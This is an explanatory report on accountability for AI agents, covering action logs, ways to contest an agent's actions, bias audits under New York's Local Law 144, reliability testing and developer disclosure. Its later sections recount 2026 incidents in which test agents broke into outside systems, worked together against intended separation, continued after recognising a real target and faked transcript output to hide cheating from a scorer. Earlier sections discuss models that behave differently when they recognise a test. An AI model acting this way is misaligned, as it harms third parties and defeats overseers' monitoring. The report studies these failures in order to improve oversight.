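Agents could make the problem with staff worse. An employer might use the log to rank employees by how quickly they approve an agent's requests. Employees would have a reason to approve requests without reading them, and the approvals in the log would mean very little. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that limit how employers use records to monitor workers. But a company can change its own policy, so employees would have better protection if someone outside the company could enforce the limits.

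### Whether affected people can contest an action

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, looked for safeguards in 63 public documents about agents and related systems. These included 46 research papers, along with technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they recorded whether a reader could clearly identify certain functions:

| Function | Documents that clearly described it |
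|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

Thirty documents clearly acknowledged that agents could affect third parties, but they seldom explained what those people could do about it. Only one document included a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about contestable AI in general, not about a working agent.

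The study measures only what the documents reveal, so it may miss complaint procedures that companies describe elsewhere. A research paper about a new method also has little reason to discuss appeals. Only one person coded most of the material, and the sample was chosen for technical detail rather than to be representative. Still, 28 documents partly described a way to challenge an action, and many of these mentioned feedback or review without making clear who would respond or what could change as a result.

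Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a trace from accountability evidence. A trace records an event, such as an agent cancelling a flight. Accountability evidence also connects the event to the person who authorised it and to a procedure that can change the outcome. If one traveller's agent cancels a booking for two, the other traveller may have no access to the agent and may not know it was involved. That traveller could have nobody to complain to, even if the airline has a perfect trace.

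### Who may question the record

Jenkins and colleagues would judge a record by whether developers, deployers, regulators, affected users and courts can each get answers to the questions they are entitled to ask, without seeing irrelevant personal information. Shi and DiFranzo also ask who may challenge an action, how they can identify it, who reviews the challenge and what remedy follows. This is close to Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a forum can ask questions and impose consequences.

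Suppose one of the shop's 40 customers starts getting scam calls after the leak. To pass this test, the shop would have to tell her that an agent had sent out her details, give her a reference number for that action and name the company responsible. She would not need to see the shop's budget or the other 39 addresses. The reviewer would have to confirm her identity, because an impostor could use the complaint to get more of her data. Once she complained, the deployer would have to keep the relevant log entries, even if it normally deleted them after 180 days.

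The reviewer would also need the power to order a remedy, such as compensation or a change to the agent's permissions. But no remedy can make the seller forget her address. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs before it is taken.

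## How must an algorithm audit change for an agent?

An audit is one way to get independent review before an agent does something irreversible. Auditors check a system against a standard, such as a rule against discrimination, and report what they find. They developed their methods mainly for programs that score or sort people, where each input produces one decision. But a shop's purchasing agent takes many steps, on websites its deployer does not control, and may take different steps the next time it runs.

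### Audits of automated decisions

Outside auditors often use paired tests, in which they submit two cases that differ in one respect and compare the results. Kline and colleagues used the same principle in a hiring experiment that compared how employers responded to different names. Auditors can run paired tests without access to a program's code, but they see only its outputs.

An internal auditor can see much more than an external one and can recommend changes before release, but works for the company being audited. Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed a framework for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). In *Auditable Agents* (2026), Nian, Yuan and colleagues credit it with mapping who is responsible for what, but say that such frameworks examine how a company develops a system and do not address what happens when a model takes actions and delegates tasks.

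New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and to publish a summary. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the *AEDT FAQ* of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

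### Audits that exist on paper

The main figure in a New York audit is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

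In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies. The other companies had not necessarily broken the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether it applies to their tools. Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

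The published ratios were often unreliable, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that 50 more people apply in the example above and nobody knows their sex. If all 50 were women and none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio about 0.53. If all 50 advanced, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

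Some audits had little connection with real hiring. One used a random-number function to invent the applicants' scores. The law also lets auditors pool data from many employers, so a company could publish an audit that included none of its own applicants. For tools that give scores, auditors had to count how many people in each group scored above the median, although employers choose their own cut-offs.

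Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's telephone hotline also misrouted 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls, so complaints were unlikely to reach the department.

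A rule like Local Law 144 for agents could easily produce similar paperwork. The law left auditors to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. These decisions affect the result even more when the system is an agent.

### From a decision to a whole run

An audit of outcomes alone would have passed the frying pan order, because the leaked addresses appear only in the record of the whole run. *A²E* (2026), which proposes an auditing system, adds that when a run fails, auditors cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the fault lay in the model's reasoning, its memory or a tool.

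Newer methods therefore examine every step the agent takes. *AgentAudit* (2026) describes software that records an agent's complete run and scores it afterwards, for example on whether the agent chose suitable tools and reported their results faithfully. Auditors can also use the full record to correct the test. In an example from *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the booking policy that solved the customer's problem. The customer would probably call this a success and the airline might not, so an audit has to specify whose interests count.

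Reading whole runs takes a lot of work, so auditors often use software to label them. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found that such labels could be correct by their rules and still mislead readers about the run. For instance, a rule that flags any payment to an unapproved account would not flag a payment to a fraudulent seller whose account somebody had approved.

Using agents as auditors adds another system to check. Practitioners interviewed for *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) wanted to know whether the agent that invented test attacks covered current techniques, and how reliably a second agent detected failures. The paper recommends recording which version of each auditing agent was used and testing it regularly. Otherwise, the audited system might appear to improve between two audits only because the auditing agents had become worse at finding faults.

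### Different results from the same task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of tests. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. The results still varied, and models that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs.

They measured the consistency of outcomes with the formula

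consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time over many runs scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so auditors need to report consistency together with the success rate. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little.

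*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar problem in more recent models. On 50 repeated tasks, results varied between runs on 18 per cent of tasks for the most stable model and 46 per cent for the least stable, Sonnet. In a larger set of 87 tasks, Sonnet solved 24 at least once but only 12 in all five attempts. A test with one run per task could not have distinguished the tasks Sonnet solved every time from those it solved only sometimes.

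Repeating tasks reveals the variation but uses up the budget. Five runs on each of 60 tasks cost about as much as one run on each of 300 tasks, so an auditor who repeats tasks learns more about consistency and less about unusual situations. The remedy also depends on the cause of the variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates randomness in the model and its surroundings from ambiguous instructions and from differences in the agent's plans. If the shop's owner asks for "the lowest price", one run might include delivery costs and another might not. A clearer instruction could fix this, but it would not help if a website had loaded too slowly.

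Long runs also multiply small risks. If each step is 99 per cent reliable and errors are independent, the share of 50-step runs with no error is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60 per cent. To raise this to 95 per cent, each step would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable. Real errors are often not independent, because one mistake can cause others, and an agent can sometimes correct a mistake before it matters. The calculation is therefore a reason to test whole runs, as good results on individual steps may give a poor idea of how often a run goes wrong.

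### Changing websites and different deployments

After an audit, the websites an agent uses may change, and so may the model behind it. Rabanser and colleagues tested some of these changes by making tools fail, altering data formats and rewording instructions. Most models coped well with broken tools and new formats, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. The researchers recommend using tests that vary such conditions automatically and repeating those tests over time.

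An audit of an agent may no longer hold after its model is updated. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. For each type of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomizing positions and promotional labels and slightly varying prices and reviews. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row in its preview version but the top row in its official release, so an audit of the preview would have misled sellers and buyers about the release.

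These models are now old, so their exact preferences matter less than how quickly one of them reversed. Retesting after every update would catch such a change, but the deployer would have to announce updates and pay for the tests. A mock shop keeps the conditions controlled but leaves out parts of real shopping. This one had no detailed product pages and no sellers who might ask for a customer file.

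Testing on real websites is more realistic but slower, and mistakes there cost real money. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the auditor chooses the test environments expected to reduce uncertainty most. According to the paper, this gives more certainty at lower cost than relying on old logs or deploying the agent. The environments must also be ones the agent would encounter in practice, so the auditor needs good information about how customers use it.

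Two deployments of the same model can behave differently. One shop's agent might need approval for every payment, while another's can spend $5,000 unsupervised. An auditor also tests the scaffolding, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their models' reliability might have been quite different with other scaffolding. An audit should therefore cover a specific combination of model, scaffolding, tools, permissions and standing instructions.

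A deployer with thousands of customers cannot afford a full audit of each combination of settings. It could have auditors test the default settings thoroughly and then test only what each customer changes. This would miss some failures that arise when two individually harmless changes combine, but it would be far better than relying on New York's pooled data, which might not describe the employer's own use of a tool at all.

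### Tests that the model recognises

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models might exploit flaws in safety tests. An agent might, for example, be more careful when a task looks artificial. A seller called "Test Seller 1" and a bank account that is never charged would make it obvious that a marketplace is a test.

Auditors can remove signs that a task is a test and generate new tasks for every audit. New tasks also make it harder for an agent to find the answers online, as Rabanser and colleagues note. To check directly whether an agent recognizes tests, auditors could give it the same order from a suspicious seller twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the agent refused the seller only when the signs were present, its good results on other tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

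However, an agent that behaved the same way both times may have recognised both versions as tests. The auditor could compare the results with logs of ordinary runs, but those logs contain customers' private data, and real tasks may differ from test tasks in other ways. Realistic tests on public marketplaces also require fake sellers, which could deceive real buyers unless the marketplace cooperates. Testing an agent before release therefore cannot replace examining what it does afterwards.

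### Whether the records can support a verdict

Nian and colleagues focus on this later examination. They list five things an auditor must be able to establish from an agent's records, and consider a system auditable only if it meets a minimum standard for all five. The table applies their list to the sample log of the frying pan order.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What the frying pan log provides |
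|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The order, the payment and the leak, but not the pages of the 12 sellers the sub-agent compared |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | No failed or blocked attempts, either because there were none or because nobody recorded them |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Enough to check the spending limit, but not whether anyone had approved the seller to receive addresses |
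| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | A chain from the payment to the owner, but no name for whoever let agents read the order file |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Hashes that expose a deleted entry, as long as someone outside the company holds the latest one |

They propose measures for each dimension. If an agent took ten actions that mattered and the log contains nine, its coverage of actions is 90 per cent. If those nine entries contain only half the necessary details, its fidelity is 50 per cent. A log can therefore include nearly every important action and still be of little use because it lacks detail.

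The paper's most useful point, illustrated in the third row, is that an audit of a rule such as "send addresses only to approved sellers" can find that the agent followed the rule, that it broke the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. If no entry records whether a seller was approved, more entries of the same kind will not help. A deployer should therefore write its rules first and then design a log that records the information needed to check them. This works for rules that software can check. The paper leaves open how to handle a rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify a customer", which depends on context.

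A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems and rated 269 of them as critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. This is only indirect evidence about audits, because a program can have serious security flaws and still keep excellent records.

The second kind concerns how much the checks disrupt an agent's work. Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and produced false alarms on 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. Checking a call and keeping a signed record of it typically added 8.3 milliseconds. That delay is not a serious obstacle, but the false alarms could be, since a run with 40 harmless calls would have about a 38 per cent chance of at least one if false alarms occurred independently.

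In the third experiment, the researchers tried to recover missing information by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's text, so that an auditor could later tell which agent had written which part. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent's identifier, it attributed between 21 and 25 per cent correctly, which is better than the alternatives but far too low to establish which agent was at fault. The method also does not show whether anyone followed a rule.

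Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they built all three tools themselves and have not fully audited any single system. They also don't say how high the minimum standards should be. Their list is a good way to find gaps in a log, but nobody has yet shown that satisfying it leads to better audits.

### An audit plan for the purchasing agent

Suppose an association of small shops commissions an audit after hearing about the frying pan fraud. The association wants to know whether the agent pays unchecked sellers, sends them customer data, or favours a marketplace that its deployer owns. The audit covers the agent with its default settings, including any sub-agents. The audit report names the exact versions of the model and scaffolding, because the findings may not apply to later versions.

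The auditors need test accounts, the complete log of every test run, a way to reset the agent's memory, and notice of any update during the audit, but they do not need the model's internal parameters. Gerchick and colleagues recommend considering a similar arrangement for hiring tools, in which auditors could run any test through an interface without seeing confidential parameters. The deployer would also have to connect the agent to a simulated payment service, so that failed tests spend no real money.

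To check for favouritism, the auditors create 300 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same offers of pans at the same price, but the offer listed on the deployer's marketplace in one task is listed on a competitor's in the other, and vice versa. In 268 pairs the agent takes the same offer in both tasks. In 24 it takes an offer only when it is on the deployer's marketplace, and in 8 only when it is on the competitor's, a difference of 16. If the agent had no preference, chance would typically produce a difference of about √32 ≈ 5.7, so this result is about 2.8 standard errors from zero and deserves an explanation.

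For fraud, they run 300 different tasks in which a seller shows warning signs, such as a new account and a very low price. Suppose the agent never pays one of these sellers. This sounds reassuring, but if the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, the auditors therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million such runs. A handy approximation for this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of runs. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

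The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the situations the agent will face. Repeating 60 tasks five times would tell the auditors less than running 300 different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. The auditors also chose situations that are rare in practice. If the agent paid the suspicious seller in 20 per cent of these tests, and 1 per cent of real runs involved such a seller, the overall rate would be 0.2 per cent, or 2,000 in a million. The association needs the 20 per cent figure to judge how the agent handles fraud and the 0.2 per cent figure to estimate its own losses.

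Software then checks the logs and flags, say, 20 of the 300 runs for sending personal data to a seller. People read all 20, along with 56 chosen at random from the other 280. Even if they find no leaks in those 56, the software could still have missed about a dozen in the runs nobody read. They should also record the cases they cannot settle from the log, since a high number would itself be a finding.

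If the deployer responds by adding a pause before the first payment to any new seller, the auditors should repeat the failed tasks and add new ones, in case the change works only for the examples in the report. They could run a smaller set of tests after each update, and a full audit if the results changed. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the association should keep every report and publish its date, version and number of runs.

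Someone also has to act on the audit's results. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require a minimum level of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to normal use, with stricter requirements where nobody reviews its work. For example, an agent might be acceptable in a shop where a person approves every order, but not in one that leaves it running unattended over a weekend.

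### Who should audit

The New York law provides some evidence about three kinds of auditor. The access in the table is what each could have in principle.

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Experience in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the developer or deployer | Potentially complete, but the client decides | Weak, since the client pays and can choose another firm | One firm declared that tools had "passed" its standards even where most applicants' demographic data was missing |
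| Independent researchers | Published documents and whatever an ordinary customer can see | Usually strong, though some depend on companies for data or computing power | A team spent hundreds of hours finding and analysing 116 audits |
| Public body | Potentially complete, if the law can compel it | Strong towards the company, but dependent on public budgets and political support | One agency found 1 problem in 32 audits, and another found at least 17 potential ones |

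Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which even hired auditors described serious difficulties in obtaining data. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the New York law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out*, a project on the same law, noted that auditors had no standardised or consistent practices to follow.

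Some practising auditors have tried to supply such rules. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) derives its criteria from the text of Local Law 144 and its authors' experience of auditing. Published criteria let outsiders see what an auditor checked, but an audit firm that writes its own criteria has some incentive to choose ones its clients can meet.

Independent researchers have less reason to please a company, but their independence also varies. OpenAI and Google gave Rabanser and colleagues computing credits for a study that included both companies' models. The researchers disclosed this, and their results were not flattering to either company. Access is a greater problem for outsiders. They can test an agent as customers, but the deployer can close their accounts, and they cannot see the logs of real runs, which may contain some of the most important failures.

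For agents that spend money or handle personal data, a public body should probably choose the auditor, require the deployer to give access and charge the deployer for the work. The deployer could not then look for a more lenient auditor, and researchers could repeat some of the tests if the public body published them. The public body would still need staff who understand the results. According to DLA Piper, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the 32 audits without consulting the city's technology office.

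## What do developers disclose, and could real incidents be traced?

A deployer may let an auditor it hires read its logs, but most outsiders have only what companies publish. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which appeared at FAccT in 2026, measures how much companies disclose. Several incidents in mid-2026 tested whether anyone could find out whose agent had acted.

### How researchers compiled the index

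Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, most of which they found by asking three AI research tools for important agents. They also checked existing lists and consulted two experts on Chinese products. Each agent had to pass the four working tests of agency and to matter in at least one of these ways:

- The public had shown a lot of interest in it, with at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the software platform GitHub.
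- Its developer was worth at least $1 billion.
- Its developer belonged to one of several industry safety or transparency initiatives.

An agent also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without software engineering skills. Thirty agents qualified by the cut-off date of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications, 13 were business platforms and 5 worked mainly through a browser.

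Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. The fields covered the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, and safety. The researchers used only public material and did not test how the agents behaved. A second person reviewed every entry.

In December 2025 the researchers sent each company a draft and gave it four weeks to correct mistakes. About 23 per cent replied, but the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. They still accept corrections through an online form.

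### What the developers had published

| Subject | What the researchers found | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| Safety | No information about testing by third parties | 23 |
| Safety | A published report on the risks and tests of the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Identification | No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
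| Identification | A stable name and list of internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Identification | Requests that look like those of a person using an ordinary browser | 6 |
| Identification | Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |
| Records | Detailed traces of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Records | Summarised reasoning without detailed traces of tool use | 6 |
| Records | No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |

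Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in only one. Developers were more willing to publish capability test results, which they did for nine agents, often without any safety results.

An empty entry in the index can mean either that a company has no test results for its agent or that it keeps them private. Even a full entry can be misleading, because the researchers recorded what companies said about their products. Anthropic, for example, says its web crawlers obey site operators' requests not to be crawled, but some operators have reported crawling that appeared to ignore such requests.

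A website can check an agent's name or signature only if the developer has published the means to do so. At most 8 of the 30 agents offered this, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. With most of the others, the marketplace in the frying pan case would have had no documented way to verify who had sent the order. Developers of business platforms generally leave it to their customers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Amazon threatened legal action over Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, because it did not identify itself as an agent.

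The findings on records are weaker evidence about traceability because they concern what the agent's own user can see. A company could show its users every step and still delete the record the next day. None of the 45 fields covers how long a deployer keeps its logs, whether a log connects a sub-agent to its parent, or whether an outsider harmed by the agent can get a copy.

### The first index

Casper and colleagues published the first index in February 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. They found that developers generally provided ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety. Staufer and colleagues found the same imbalance a year later.

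The figures from the two indexes don't show whether disclosure improved, because the indexes cover different kinds of agent. The first included a number of projects by academic groups, which also answered the researchers' letters more often than companies did. The questions changed as well, with only nine fields keeping their old definitions and 16 entirely new. Measuring progress would require asking the same questions about the agents that appear in both indexes.

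Neither index helps much with agents that companies use only internally. The later one excludes them by design, and Staufer and colleagues call them much more opaque. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were internal agents.

### Three cases from 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic later found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. A third case reportedly involved OpenAI's agents and an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

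| | Hugging Face | Three organisations | Medicare portal (reported dates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11–13 July | On several occasions, the earliest in April | 18 June |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, which cut off access on 13 July | Anthropic, when it searched its own records from 23 July | OpenAI knew by August |
| When the developer connected it to its agents | 20 July | 23–24 July | August |
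| When the affected party was told | 20 July | 27 July, though Anthropic had reached only two of the three by 30 July | 10 September |
| Time from first action to notification | 9 days | At least 88 days for the earliest | 84 days |

Notification was quickest where the victim had noticed the attack on its own. If the reported dates for the Medicare portal are right, OpenAI already knew for at least ten of the 84 days of delay. Only a decision by OpenAI, not better identifiers or logs, could have shortened that part of the delay. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, covers the Hugging Face attack and the events around it but does not mention the portal.

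### How two companies matched their records

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records of the attack. But records of what the agent did on Hugging Face's computers could not identify the model that powered it.

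OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Investigators linked the activity to a hacking test and found an account at another online service where the agents had stored files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials.

On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about these credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Three separate traces now matched, and OpenAI announced the next day that its models were behind the attack.

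Neither company could have made this connection so firmly from its own records. It also depended partly on luck, because the alert on 19 July came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

OpenAI had chances to act before its agents broke into Hugging Face. By about 26 May, one of its teams had seen an agent exchange messages with others and reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in. OpenAI acknowledges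 that its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs.

So live monitoring had worked to some extent, and the failure was mostly in how people responded to the alerts. OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot rule out danger within another 30 minutes of a serious alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but detecting an attack it has already studied is easier than detecting a new one.

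### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning.

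About 1,200 agents had joined an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers could trace how the agents divided tasks by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that came from that agent, directly or through others.

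A log like the one for the frying pan order would not have captured this. It records which agent started each sub-agent, but these agents had not started one another. They were separate copies working on separate tasks, and they took instructions from strangers on a message board. To trace this kind of delegation, an investigator needs the messages as well as the record of which agent started which.

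The records had several gaps:

- The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR had to estimate these, and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.
- Many transcripts lacked short passages, often because a reset had wiped an agent's recent activity.
- The agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimates that METR's copy of the main message board contains at least 95 per cent of what they exchanged through that software service, but some messages went through outside services.

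Agents had also tampered with the evidence. To hide their cheating from an automated scorer, they developed a way to make a transcript show a false result for a command. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, though all the cases it saw were small. OpenAI, however, states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received, or OpenAI's reviewers missed these cases.

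METR could not rule out that agents had altered the message board. It considers this unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. However, OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the system that stored it. If OpenAI had regularly sent the latest hash of the message log to an outside service, investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed earlier messages.

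Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes), so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they describe as significantly worse than that of human researchers. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free but few victims of an ordinary agent could afford.

### A search that Anthropic could have made earlier

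From the start, Anthropic had the records it needed to trace its own incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). The earliest had happened in April. The two organisations it had been able to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

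Attribution was easy here because each transcript belonged to a particular run of a particular model. Most of the delay came before anyone looked at the transcripts. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly, and that live monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The transcripts also indicate that the models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. An unreleased model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The models' written reasoning helps to explain the incidents, but, like any such reasoning, it may not accurately reflect why they acted as they did.

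A developer's transcripts are less useful for finding everyone an agent has affected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic does not say who owned the other 14 or whether those owners know about it.

### Whether an identifier would have helped

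Hugging Face knew by 16 July that an AI agent was responsible, and an identifier on the agents' requests might have saved it several days by showing whose agent it was and whom to call. But the agents worked through other people's accounts and passed many requests through outside services, which could easily have removed an identifier or replaced it with their own. The account names in Hugging Face's records would have pointed to users who had nothing to do with the attack. OpenAI's server name was one of the most useful traces, although nobody had intended it as an identifier.

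Identifiers would have been more reliable inside OpenAI, where the company controlled the systems. Until early July, many agents used the same credential for a shared software service, so it did not identify which agent had done what. On the message board, agents used names they had made up. METR's researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to two agents with similar names. If OpenAI had given every agent its own ID and automatically attached it to each message, the researchers would have avoided this confusion and spent less time matching messages to transcripts.

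An identifier would probably have made little difference in Anthropic's case. The organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they are unlikely to have checked who was sending the requests. Anthropic could already tell which model had acted.

### Who controls the investigation

OpenAI decided which dates METR could investigate and agreed on seven questions. It could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of METR's terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important without an explanation in the text. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

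The choice of records also mattered. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added a much broader set, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the researchers back to fill the gaps they had pointed out, but the researchers could ask only for records they had reason to think existed.

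METR had wanted a fuller investigation after such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this would also examine whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators after serious incidents, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates American plane crashes. METR's own account supports the case for such a power, because its researchers admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though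 they stand by their conclusions.

### Tests and ordinary use

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents happened in developers' own tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Each time, the developer had trained the model and kept complete or nearly complete transcripts. The actions of the kitchenware shop's agent would be harder to reconstruct, because the model developer, the deployer, the marketplace and the payment service would each hold part of the record, and none would have to show its part to the shop.

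In other respects the shop's case would be easier. Its agent used its own credentials, made one purchase and had no reason to hide anything. The agents in the tests were told to break into computers, and some went on to tamper with their transcripts. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often commercial agents cause harm or how often people trace it. They also include only cases that somebody noticed or went looking for. Two organisations learned of intruders in their systems only because Anthropic searched its records. A small deployer that keeps no transcripts would have nothing to search.

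## Which research communities took up these ideas?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers have both taken up work on agents, though often different parts of it. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control, including systems that do not exist yet. AI ethics researchers mostly study the harm that existing systems do, particularly to disadvantaged people, and who should be held accountable for it. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack came from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. But the 2024 proposals for identifiers, logs and live monitoring appeared at FAccT, a conference better known for work on discrimination.

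### Authors from both fields

The 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues had 22 authors. Fourteen were at the University of Cambridge, including one at its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. The others worked at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at universities in Canada and the United States.

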